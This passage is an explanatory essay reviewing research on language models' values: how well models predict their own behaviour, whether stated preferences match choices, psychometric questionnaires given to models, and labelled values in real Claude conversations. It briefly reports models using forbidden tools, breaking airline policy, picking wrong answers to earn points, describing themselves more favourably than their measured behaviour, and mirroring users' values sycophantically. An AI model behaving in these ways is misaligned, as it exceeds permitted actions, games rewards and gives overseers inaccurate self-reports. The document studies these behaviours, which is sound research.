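The rate of each behaviour is measured in several conditions. For giving up correct answers, the conditions are exam subjects, so a model might give up its correct answer on 10% of geography questions and 40% of law questions. The model predicts its rate in each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar averaged the scores over all combinations of model and behaviour, except those in which the measured rates were too noisy or hardly varied between conditions.

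The simplest question described a situation and asked in how many "out of 100 situations like this" the model would take the action. Other versions included more information or asked about a different subject.

| Source of the prediction | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
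| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | None needed | 0.53 |

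The version closest to a values questionnaire reached only 0.09. It named two conflicting values and asked how often the model would put one first.

A model's account of itself predicted its behaviour only weakly, even when it had the exact test questions. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between conditions. Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

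A model had no advantage in making predictions from its own record. Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the same record than the model itself did, though it may just be better at reading such records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own records and each other's. The correlations were 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's.

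### Why the other models' answers did better

The 0.35 is an average over ten or eleven models' answers, and averaging cancels some of the errors in single answers. If each answer correlates at *r* with the target's behaviour, and any two answers correlate at *c* with each other, the average of *k* answers correlates with the behaviour at

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

If *r* = 0.25, *k* = 10 and *c* = 0.5 (an invented value), the result is about 0.34, so averaging alone could explain nearly all of the lead. The 0.35 is good evidence that other models' answers contain useful information about the target, but it doesn't show that any one of them predicts the target better than the target predicts itself.

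The one-to-one comparison avoids this problem. Models' answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's, a self-advantage of 0.02. (The 0.27 is slightly above the 0.24 in the table, probably because this comparison skips constant answers instead of scoring them as zero.)

The self-advantage had looked much larger for exam accuracy (0.17) and forbidden tools (0.21) in the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to develop their methods. In a final test on conditions they had set aside, with predictions registered in advance, the figures fell to 0.03 and −0.11.

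Even if models were reliably better at predicting their own behaviour, self-knowledge might not be the reason. Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked them to predict another named model's accuracy. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own behaviour (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model that finds a question hard apparently predicts that others will too.

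These results are evidence against treating a model's self-report as information that only the model has. When nobody has measured a behaviour, a self-report may still be useful as a rough forecast of what AI assistants in general do.

The correlations concern only *where* a model misbehaves most, but studies of values are often about overall levels, such as whether one model is more honest than another. Self-reports were no better at predicting overall levels either. Predictions from a model's description of itself were off by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 23 points when Blandfort and Pawar used the average of the other models' self-reports instead.

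### How much the models differed

If all models behave alike, even perfect self-knowledge can't produce a self-advantage. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*(pool) / *c*(noise))²

Here *r*(pool) is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c*(noise) is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If these were 0.6 and 0.8, the share would be 1 − 0.75² = 0.44.

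The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for picking wrong answers for points, because the models largely found the same subjects hard or tempting. A self-advantage near zero therefore means little for these two behaviours. The share was 0.62 for forbidden tools, 0.76 for demographic bias and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy, so there was much more behaviour specific to each model to predict.

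The models' behaviour differed most in the airline results, but these gave one of the weakest tests because they cover only seven conditions per model. With seven conditions, a single correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they may have predicted badly because a long exchange is hard to forecast.

Demographic bias is a better test, because it has 33 conditions and the models saw everything they would later respond to. Their answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.26 with their behaviour, the same as their answers about AI agents in general, while the other models' averaged answers correlated at 0.29. However, after Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' behaviour predicted, a model's own answers still had a correlation of 0.15 with the remainder. This might reflect some self-knowledge,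 but a model could also produce the same result by interpreting the questions in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture.

The frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models' on the four behaviours that allowed a comparison. The estimated difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement with scale remains possible.

### Answers that flatter the model

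Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. They predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves on the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, and higher rates for themselves on exam accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is descriptive.

The most extreme case was forbidden tools. Every model answered that it would never use them, but the measured rates were 42 points higher on average. The word "you" seems to make models treat a question about frequency as one about policy, and answer with a rule such as "I would not". This resembles social desirability bias in people, which survey researchers address with the *list experiment*. Some respondents get a list of harmless behaviours, and others get the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only *how many* apply to them, so the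 difference between the groups' averages gives an estimate of the rate without anyone admitting to the sensitive behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four behaviours, the correlation between the estimates and the measured rates was 0.00. It is therefore unlikely that most of the failure comes from models hiding rates they know.

They recommend asking about AI agents in general when direct measurement is impossible. This removes much of the bias but did not make predictions more accurate. Predictions from a description were off by an average of 27 points with the general question and 25 with the personal one. Answers to the general question overstated how often models picked wrong answers to earn points by 31 percentage points, while the models' answers about themselves were nearly right on average.

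### The reason a model gives for its choice

Researchers can also ask a model to explain a choice it has just made. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared such explanations with tendencies inferred from many choices. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most.

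For each model, setting and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the number of levels by which A is better than B on an attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute in the model's choices. The attribute that adds most in favour of the predicted option is its *driver*. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.8, so safety is the driver.

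On 100 new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the models named the driver only 61.0% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver supports an option the model rejected, so a sensible explanation can't match it. Leaving those cases out would raise the 61.0% to as much as 76%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because usually only a few attributes favour the chosen option. If the ratings are drawn evenly, each option is better on exactly one attribute in 24% of problems, and in those problems a model needs no self-knowledge to name the attribute that drove its choice. When the regression predicts the choice correctly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would name the same one as the regression at least 59% of the time.

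In a further experiment, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the attribute named in the explanation differed from the driver of the choice, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The explanations therefore often named an attribute that influenced the choice, but not the one that influenced it most.

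When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of their answers. Freedman and Toni take this as evidence that the models don't name attributes arbitrarily. It isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone guessing how a sensible person would choose would also leave out an irrelevant attribute.

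### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some studies find a much closer match. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five unnamed frontier models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which of the two they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

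The match between stated preferences and behaviour was much weaker when the models had to do other work. Slama and colleagues had five models answer reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, and one tended to be less accurate. On longer tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect, which agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result for writing.

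The donation advice matched so well partly because the task nearly repeats the original question. The model sees the same pairs in both tasks, and only the wording changes, from what the model prefers to what the user should do. The advice even matched the pairwise preferences more closely than the models' direct rankings of 36 recipients did (0.91 to 0.92). Ajzen and Fishbein found this kind of correspondence between question and behaviour necessary for prediction in people. The advice is therefore closer to a second measurement of the same preference than to a test of its wider effects.

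Hua and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, which they describe as an interim note. For most models, value rankings fitted to pairwise choices agreed with behaviour in a small set of automated test conversations. But rewording borderline requests to express a model's preferred values generally didn't change whether the model refused them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers failed to predict parts of their behaviour in games. The test used only the final round, so planning ahead can't explain the mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model won for itself.

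Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies on both sides of this question, including the one by Slama and colleagues, have no baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without consulting that model. The donation data could provide one by showing how well one model's preferences predict another model's advice. If they predicted it at 0.90, most of the match between a model's preferences and its own advice would come from a shared view of which recipients deserve money. At 0.30, the preferences would be specific to each model, and asking a model about them would provide information that asking a different model could not.

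## Forty-five questionnaires given to fifty models

Researchers can also examine a questionnaire by looking at which answers go together. Suppose people who agree with "I go out of my way to help my friends" also tend to agree with "It upsets me to see someone suffer". The two items may share a cause, such as benevolence. *Factor analysis* starts from the correlations between items and works back to a small number of possible causes, or *factors*. In the simplest version, a single factor *F* affects every answer:

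*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*F* + *e*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the standardised answer to item *i*, *e*ᵢ is the part specific to that item, and λᵢ, the item's *loading*, is how strongly the answer depends on the factor. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and a researcher can work out the loadings from those correlations.

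The cultural map relies on a related method, principal component analysis. If *k* scores all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component, or top weighted sum, carries a share of the total variance equal to

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For three items that correlate at 0.5, the share is two thirds.

Neither method shows why the answers correlate. A person who agrees with nearly everything will agree with both items about kindness, so a group that includes several such people will produce the same correlation as a group that differs in benevolence. Items worded in the opposite direction, such as "Other people's problems bore me", help to separate the two explanations, because a benevolent person rejects them and someone who agrees with nearly everything accepts them.

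### One component across most of the questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models from 16 developers. The questionnaires cover personality, emotion, mental health, wellbeing, styles of thinking and values, including Schwartz's. They sent each item in a separate request, without specifying who was supposed to be answering. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by their loadings on that questionnaire's first factor or component, and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores.

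The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. By the formula above, 45 scores would produce a first component of the same size if every pair correlated at about 0.46. If the scores were unrelated, the first component would explain only about 8% by chance. Thirty-two of the 45 scores correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in either direction. The highest correlations were for tests of empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94), difficulty in regulating emotions (0.93) and general personality (0.93).

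When an item appeared twice with an identical prompt, models gave the same answer only 70.5% of the time. This random variation can't explain the shared component, because noise weakens correlations and would make such a component harder to find.

The 47.1% applies to these specially weighted scores, not to the raw answers or the scores psychologists normally calculate. A questionnaire's first factor usually captures much of what its answers have in common, so the method readily picks up any habit that affects every questionnaire. The study also has no human comparison, so it is unknown how much smaller the first component would be in people's answers. It would probably still be sizeable, because several of the questionnaires ask about anxiety or distress, and people who score high on one are likely to score high on the others.

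### Inner experience, favourable answers or a response habit

Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension". They interpret it partly as how readily a model agrees with statements that it has feelings, sensations and other experiences, and partly as social desirability.

Their most direct evidence comes from three psychology students who, without knowing the hypothesis, rated 300 items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray a person. For 289 of the items, the researchers compared these ratings with the correlation between models' answers and the component. With the other ratings held constant, items about inner life tended to have more positive correlations (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and flattering items more negative ones (−0.41). All six ratings together explained 22.1% of the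 variation in the correlations.

In a second test, the models answered as a typical human. The researchers expected models to disagree less when they didn't have to claim any experience as their own, and the variance between models fell by about 61% on average. The researchers then averaged each model's original answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had fallen most. These averages correlated with the component at 0.86.

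That correlation supports the first reading less than it appears to. Since disagreement fell so much overall, the weighted average probably covers most of the items, and a model that simply picks high numbers would have a high average across them. Comparing the weighted average with an unweighted one would show whether the weights matter.

A response habit could also produce the link with social desirability. Suppose one model answers 5 to every flattering item and 1 to every unflattering one, while another answers 3 to everything. The second model gives higher answers to the unflattering items and lower answers to the flattering ones, which is the pattern Plisiecki and colleagues found at the high end of the component, but it may just be choosing the midpoint. The battery includes a good check for such habits, a questionnaire called Gavagai that uses a made-up word. Its answers can't reflect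 a real trait, so a strong correlation between Gavagai and the component would suggest a response habit.

Scoring may explain some of the most puzzling items. "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" correlates with the component at 0.82, but "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" correlates at −0.70. The second item comes from the BIS/BAS scales, which account for seven of the ten most negative correlations. The published scales run from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", so a high number means disagreement. Plisiecki and colleagues don't describe reversing these answers. If the answers weren't reversed, models high on the component tended to agree with both statements. That would fit equally well with the inner-experience reading and with a habit of agreeing.

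Shared training is another possible explanation. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They point out that models from the same developer differ widely, which is evidence against the idea that each developer gives its models a single style. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52. The more capable model scored much lower in both pairs, so differences in how carefully models answer might also contribute. Plisiecki and colleagues propose testing the same model at several stages of training, which would distinguish these explanations better than testing more finished models.

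Researchers who use Schwartz's values questionnaires usually subtract a respondent's average answer from each of that respondent's scores. This removes the effect of a general tendency to pick high numbers, but not of a preference for flattering answers.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

If one habit affects answers to many questionnaires, tests of related qualities will correlate even when none of them is valid. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, therefore looked at behaviour as well. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism against Black people, and morality. To check reliability, they reworded the items, reversed the order of the options, or changed the colon after "Your answer" to a question mark. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged across the 17 models using the paper's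 published figures.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Options reversed | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Colon changed to a question mark | 92% | 89% | 88% |

Jung and colleagues consider the result for rewording acceptable because 144 Americans who answered both versions also changed many of their answers. Their criterion is lenient, since a model fails only if it is an outlier among individual people. They count the middle row as a failure because reversing the options has little effect on people's answers. One small model, Gemma 3 1B, kept none of its answers on the racism test when the options were reversed and all of them when the punctuation changed. Always picking the first option would produce this pattern, and a researcher who varied only the punctuation would have called the model perfectly reliable.

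The tests correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (0.47). Models that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection (0.43), and models that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues take this as evidence of validity. But with 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant, and none of these three does. A tendency to reject prejudiced statements and accept fair-sounding ones could also produce the first and third correlations.

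To measure behaviour, Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. On all three topics, test scores correlated negatively or only weakly positively with behaviour. Some of the models that most firmly rejected sexist or racist statements showed the most bias in their letters or recommendations. Jung and colleagues conclude that the tests don't reflect how the models behave.

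The letters are a doubtful standard for judging a test of sexism. Their score compares how often stereotypically male and female words appear in letters for men and women, averaged over five word lists. A score of 1 means no difference. The list of "communal" words, which count as female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so praising "her work" adds a communal word to a letter and praising "his work" does not. If this raised the communal score to 4 and the other four lists showed no difference, the average would be (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6. The models' averages were between 1.42 and 1.75, so the score may mostly reflect how often they use pronouns.

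The housing task has a different problem, which is that model size alone could produce a negative correlation between the racism test and the housing score. That score is the gap in prosperity between the neighbourhoods a model recommends to white users and those it recommends to Black users. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. A model that knows nothing about the neighbourhoods can't steer users to richer or poorer ones, however it answers questions about race. Jung and colleagues also observe that larger models tended to get lower racism scores on the test. Even so, a company that relied on the test would have missed that the larger models treated white and Black users differently.

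### Many models, or one model in many roles

Both studies compute all their correlations across models, treating each model as one person. A researcher can instead give one model many persona prompts and treat the responses as if they came from different people. An invented example shows how much this choice matters.

| Respondent | "I like helping others" | "I like being in charge" |
|---|---|---|
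| Model A | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 |
| Model A as a nurse | 6 | 2 |
| Model A as a teacher | 5 | 3 |
| Model A as an executive | 3 | 5 |

Across the three models, the two items correlate at +1, perhaps because the models differ in how readily they agree. Across the three roles, they correlate at −1, because model A plays nurses as kind and executives as liking power. A factor found in one set of respondents may not exist in the other, since the first correlation reflects differences between models and the second reflects what one model associates with different occupations.

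Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis because it needs a sample of individuals who differ in meaningful ways. They argue that nobody has established what such a sample would be for language models.

### The circle of human values

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly the prompts affect the structure. In people, Schwartz values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to be important to the same people, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Rozen and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, a 57-item questionnaire on nineteen values. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five kinds of prompt, with all the items in one conversation.

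For each kind of prompt, the researchers calculated the correlations between the nineteen values and used *multidimensional scaling* to turn them into a flat map, on which strongly correlated values are close together. They then aligned this map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances between each value's two positions. A total of 0 would mean the maps were identical. The table averages the results over the six models at a temperature of 0.7.

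| Instruction added to the questionnaire | Average distance from the human map | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.44–0.88 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.42 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Title and surname | 0.36 | 0.12–0.57 |
| A short persona written by the model | 0.34 | 0.22–0.58 |
| One important value | 0.15 | 0.10–0.22 |

Without a persona, the models did not reproduce the human pattern. This is weak evidence that their values are incoherent, because the 300 runs differ only by chance, as one forgetful person's repeated answers would. GPT-4's average answers under this prompt also ranked following rules first among its values, where people rank it sixteenth, and caring for people close to oneself eighteenth, where people rank it first.

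The most successful prompt, which Rozen and colleagues call a "Value Anchor", told the model to answer as a person who values something specific, such as obeying all rules and laws. The anchored value got the highest score, and scores fell with distance around the circle, roughly following a cosine curve in most models. That is enough to produce the human pattern. Suppose value *i* is at angle θᵢ and the anchor is at angle α, and the model gives the value a score of

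*s*ᵢ = cos(θᵢ − α)

If the researcher spaces the anchors evenly around the circle, the correlation between the scores for values *i* and *j* is cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). It is close to 1 for neighbours and −1 for opposites, so the correlations produce a circle.

Rozen and colleagues argue that the models implicitly understand how human values fit together. This seems right, since each prompt mentioned one value and the model had to fill in the other eighteen. But the researchers created the differences between respondents by choosing the anchors and using them evenly. The result is good evidence that the models know which values tend to go together in people. This knowledge is separate from the values the models affirm without a persona.

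The same question applies to the strongest positive result for psychological tests on language models. Jung and colleagues report that Serapio-García and colleagues found high reliability and validity for a personality test in 8 of 18 models. Serapio-García and colleagues, who first released the work in 2023 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, created a sample by adding randomly chosen persona descriptions to the prompts.

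Jung and colleagues reply that the results may depend on which personas the researchers chose. A model told to answer as a shy person can answer every item about parties consistently, and the test will appear reliable because the model follows its instructions. Jung and colleagues also report that two other teams that applied factor analysis to personality tests found arbitrary factors that didn't match those in human data. The positive result therefore supports using the test to measure the personality a model portrays, rather than one of its own, at least for the eight models that passed. A harder test would be whether scores still correlate as they do in humans on traits that the persona descriptions don't mention.

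### Simulating real respondents

Researchers can avoid choosing personas arbitrarily by copying real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work and their attitudes to change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, role and education, and had the models answer the same 68 items. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers matched the human data, combining the distribution of answers, the correlations between items and three other properties.

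The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people, compared with the full sample, scored 0.89. A *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that generates random answers with realistic frequencies and correlations, scored 0.82 without using a language model. The copula was fitted to the answers of the 163 other employees, while the model was given only profiles, so the near tie is a better result for the model than it may seem. But a researcher who already has those answers would gain little from the model.

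The models did reproduce some group differences. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched only the role in a profile between manager and non-manager, the answers shifted by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. For education, the shift was 0.33 and the real difference was 0.44.

Individual simulated employees were less realistic. Their answers varied too little from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for people, even though the prompt asked for the full range of the scale. A simple classifier could almost always tell a model's answers from human ones. On a work engagement questionnaire, for 10 of the 37 models, the factors in their answers resembled the human factors no more than expected by chance. Libovický likewise found that models' answers were too strongly correlated with one another.

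Such errors can lead to false findings. In the human survey, attitudes to change appear to affect performance partly through engagement at work. Researchers estimate such an indirect effect by multiplying the two steps, here 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects that were absent from the human data, and four were statistically significant in the models' answers. A formula fitted to the simulated employees' answers predicted real people's answers less accurately than guessing the average for everyone. Its mean *R*² was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a formula fitted to human answers.

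## Values labelled in real conversations with Claude

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined what Claude had already written to its users, whereas in the studies described so far, researchers chose what the models responded to. (This Huang is not the one who led the dilemma study.) The team at Anthropic labelled the values in hundreds of thousands of conversations, and describes the result as the first large-scale map of the values an AI system expresses in use.

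### From 700,000 conversations to five domains

The team drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 91% of them. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and the researchers saw only aggregated results. The work had four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgment each conversation needed. Asking for a chemical formula is at the lowest of four levels, and asking whether to leave a tech job in the city for a rural homestead is at the highest. The team kept the top two levels, which left 308,210 conversations (44%).
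2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values that the assistant's replies expressed or demonstrated, in one to four words each. With another prompt, it listed the user's values, but only those the user had stated explicitly.
3. Sonnet also classified how the assistant responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance, and Haiku named the task.
4. Software grouped Claude's 3,307 distinct values by similarity of meaning, first into 266 clusters, then into 26 and finally into five domains. The researchers corrected the names by hand.

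Practical values, such as efficiency, accounted for 31.4% of the values recorded. Epistemic values, such as logical consistency, accounted for 22.2%, social values for 21.4%, protective values for 13.9% and personal values for 11.1%. The researchers had asked the software for five domains, so the number of domains is not a finding. The software grouped values whose names mean similar things, even if they rarely occur in the same conversations, whereas factor analysis would group values that tend to occur together.

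The definition of a value includes any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question, so "clarity" and "child safety" both count.

### Labelling two exchanges

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In one, a user asks the assistant to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant replies that it shouldn't take a position on a religious matter, sets out scholars' arguments on both sides and suggests consulting a scholar. When the user insists that it is forbidden and asks for a trustworthy text, the assistant says it can't give personal opinions and repeats both sides. In the other, a user asks for shorter titles for products such as artificial desserts, and the assistant supplies them.

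| Feature | Currency trading in Islam | Product titles |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's values | Epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise | Helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence |
| Values the assistant put into words | Epistemic humility, deference to expertise | None |
| User's values | Religious conviction, Islamic law adherence | Clarity, conciseness, efficiency |
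| Response to the user's values | Neutral acknowledgment | Mild support |

The value labels for the assistant in the religious exchange are plausible, but another reader might have written "caution" or "evasiveness". The response label is harder to defend. Under the labelling prompt, strong resistance includes any case where the assistant refuses a request or declines to answer at any point. This assistant never wrote the one-sided text the user wanted, so the rule, read literally, would label its response strong resistance. The reported rate of resistance depends on how often the labeller departed from its rule, which one example doesn't show.

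### Common values, tasks and responses

Helpfulness was the most common value in Claude's replies, and the labeller found it in 23.4% of the subjective conversations. Professionalism followed at 22.9%, transparency at 17.4%, clarity at 16.6% and thoroughness at 14.3%. Conversations had four labels on average, so these five values made up nearly a quarter of all labels. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. Users' values were more spread out, with authenticity the most common at 3.8%.

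To find out which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value occurred in a task, *O*, with the number *E* expected if values and tasks were unrelated:

residual = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the overall shares of the value and the task. A residual above 4.33 is statistically significant after correcting for 3,307 comparisons. Relationship advice was associated with "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Discussions of controversial history were associated with "historical accuracy" (a residual of 24.55), and discussions of technology ethics with "human agency". Claude's values also changed with the values users expressed. The labeller tended to find the same value in Claude's replies when users valued authenticity or efficiency, but tended to find ethical integrity, harm prevention and honesty when users valued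 deception.

These residuals are good evidence that the associations exist, but they don't measure the strength of the associations. Huang and colleagues use them to compare associations, although a residual grows with the number of cases. If we ignore *p* and *q*, which are usually small, a value expected 100 times and found 200 times has a residual of 10. A value expected 10,000 times and found 12,000 times has a residual of 20, although it was found only a fifth more often than expected.

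Claude mostly supported the values that users brought.

| Response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

Strong support was most typical when users valued things like community building. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledges a concern but offers another perspective, was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance occurred mainly when users sought harmful, explicit or unethical content.

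Leaving out the last row raises strong support to 44% and strong resistance to 4.7%, but it is unclear how many conversations belong in that row. It contains 35.7% of conversations, whereas the labeller found no user values in 54.9% when asked to list them. The prompt for classifying Claude's responses also covered values that a user "strongly implies", which probably explains the difference. So in at least 19% of conversations, the labeller classified Claude's response to a value that it hadn't recorded when it listed the user's values.

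### How much depends on what users ask

The frequency of a value in these data reflects users' requests as well as Claude's tendencies:

overall rate = sum over tasks of (the task's share of conversations × the rate within that task)

The labeller found strong resistance in 9.4% of conversations about creative fiction but only 0.7% of those about software development, so the overall rate depends partly on what people use Claude for. If a fifth of conversations were about fiction and the rest about software development, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 9.4% + 0.8 × 0.7% = 2.4%. If four fifths were about fiction, it would be 7.7%, even if Claude responded to each kind of request as before. Comparisons between Claude models have the same problem, because people use the models for different tasks.

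A researcher who wants to know what people encountered on Claude.ai that week needs this mixture, because it includes conversations in the proportions in which they occurred, which no questionnaire does. For that purpose, the 3.0% is a reasonable estimate, subject to labelling errors. But it doesn't measure how readily Claude resists users in general, and it could change within a month if a new group of users arrived. Rates within tasks are better evidence of Claude's tendencies, though users may ask for different things within the same task. The 9.4% for fiction, for instance, depends on how many of those users wanted scenes that Claude is trained to refuse.

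### Echoed values and everyday competence

A reply can also express a value just because the user asked for it. The prompt for labelling Claude's values begins with an instruction to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. The three tasks in which users most often voiced authenticity were marketing, fiction and career materials. If someone asks for a cover letter that sounds authentic and Claude writes one, both the user and Claude are likely to get the label "authenticity".

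The published frequencies suggest that this matters a great deal. The labeller found authenticity in Claude's replies in about 43% of conversations where users voiced it, and in about 3% of those where users voiced no value. In a second sample, Huang and colleagues found that Claude's replies shared a value with the user in 20.1% of conversations where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the research for a general audience, acknowledges that some of this mirroring is appropriate and some is sycophancy, and that these results can't distinguish the two.

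Labels such as "helpfulness" raise a different problem, because they may only describe the job. Almost any competent answer to a request for a shorter product title is helpful, clear and efficient. Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the prompt that counted only values Claude put into words and left out ordinary politeness and professionalism. Helpfulness fell from 23.4% to 2.5% and professionalism from 22.9% to 0.9%. The new instructions account for part of that drop, but it still shows that the top of the ranking depends on whether doing the job properly counts as a value. The team included such values because the developers designed Claude to be helpful and professional, which is a defensible choice for describing its replies. But a high count doesn't establish that Claude gives helpfulness priority over other values when they conflict.

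Huang and colleagues also report that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least between tasks. They suggest that these values might guide Claude in a way similar to human values, which Schwartz defined as extending across situations. But transparency and helpfulness still varied widely, with standard deviations across tasks of 1.23 and 1.30 times their means. A label that fits nearly any good answer will also appear in most tasks, whatever the model's values are.

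Cases of strong resistance avoid both problems. Claude can't be echoing a user whose request it refuses, and the refusal shows which consideration it put first. Claude stated at least one value in 91% of these conversations, compared with 59% of those with strong support. Anthropic suggests that they might reveal Claude's "deepest, most immovable values". They are probably the study's best evidence of priorities, but they cover a narrow range of conflicts. A refusal to explain hacking techniques shows that Claude put preventing harm above doing what the user wanted, but it is little evidence of how Claude would choose between other values, such as honesty and kindness when a friend's poem is bad.

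### What the reviewers agreed to

Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers judged the labels for Claude's values accurate in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to nearly 100%). The reviewers accepted the labels for users' values in 93.8% of cases and for response types in 90.0%. Users had submitted these 80 conversations as feedback, so the sample may not have been typical of the full set of 308,210.

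The six reviewers saw the labeller's output before they judged it. They were told to think of the values they would have chosen, then check that the output covered these well and inferred neither too much nor too little. This is a sensible check for gross errors, but several lists of values can seem reasonable for the same reply. A reviewer who accepts "epistemic humility" might have written "caution" without the suggestion. The team didn't test whether two reviewers would give a conversation the same labels, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

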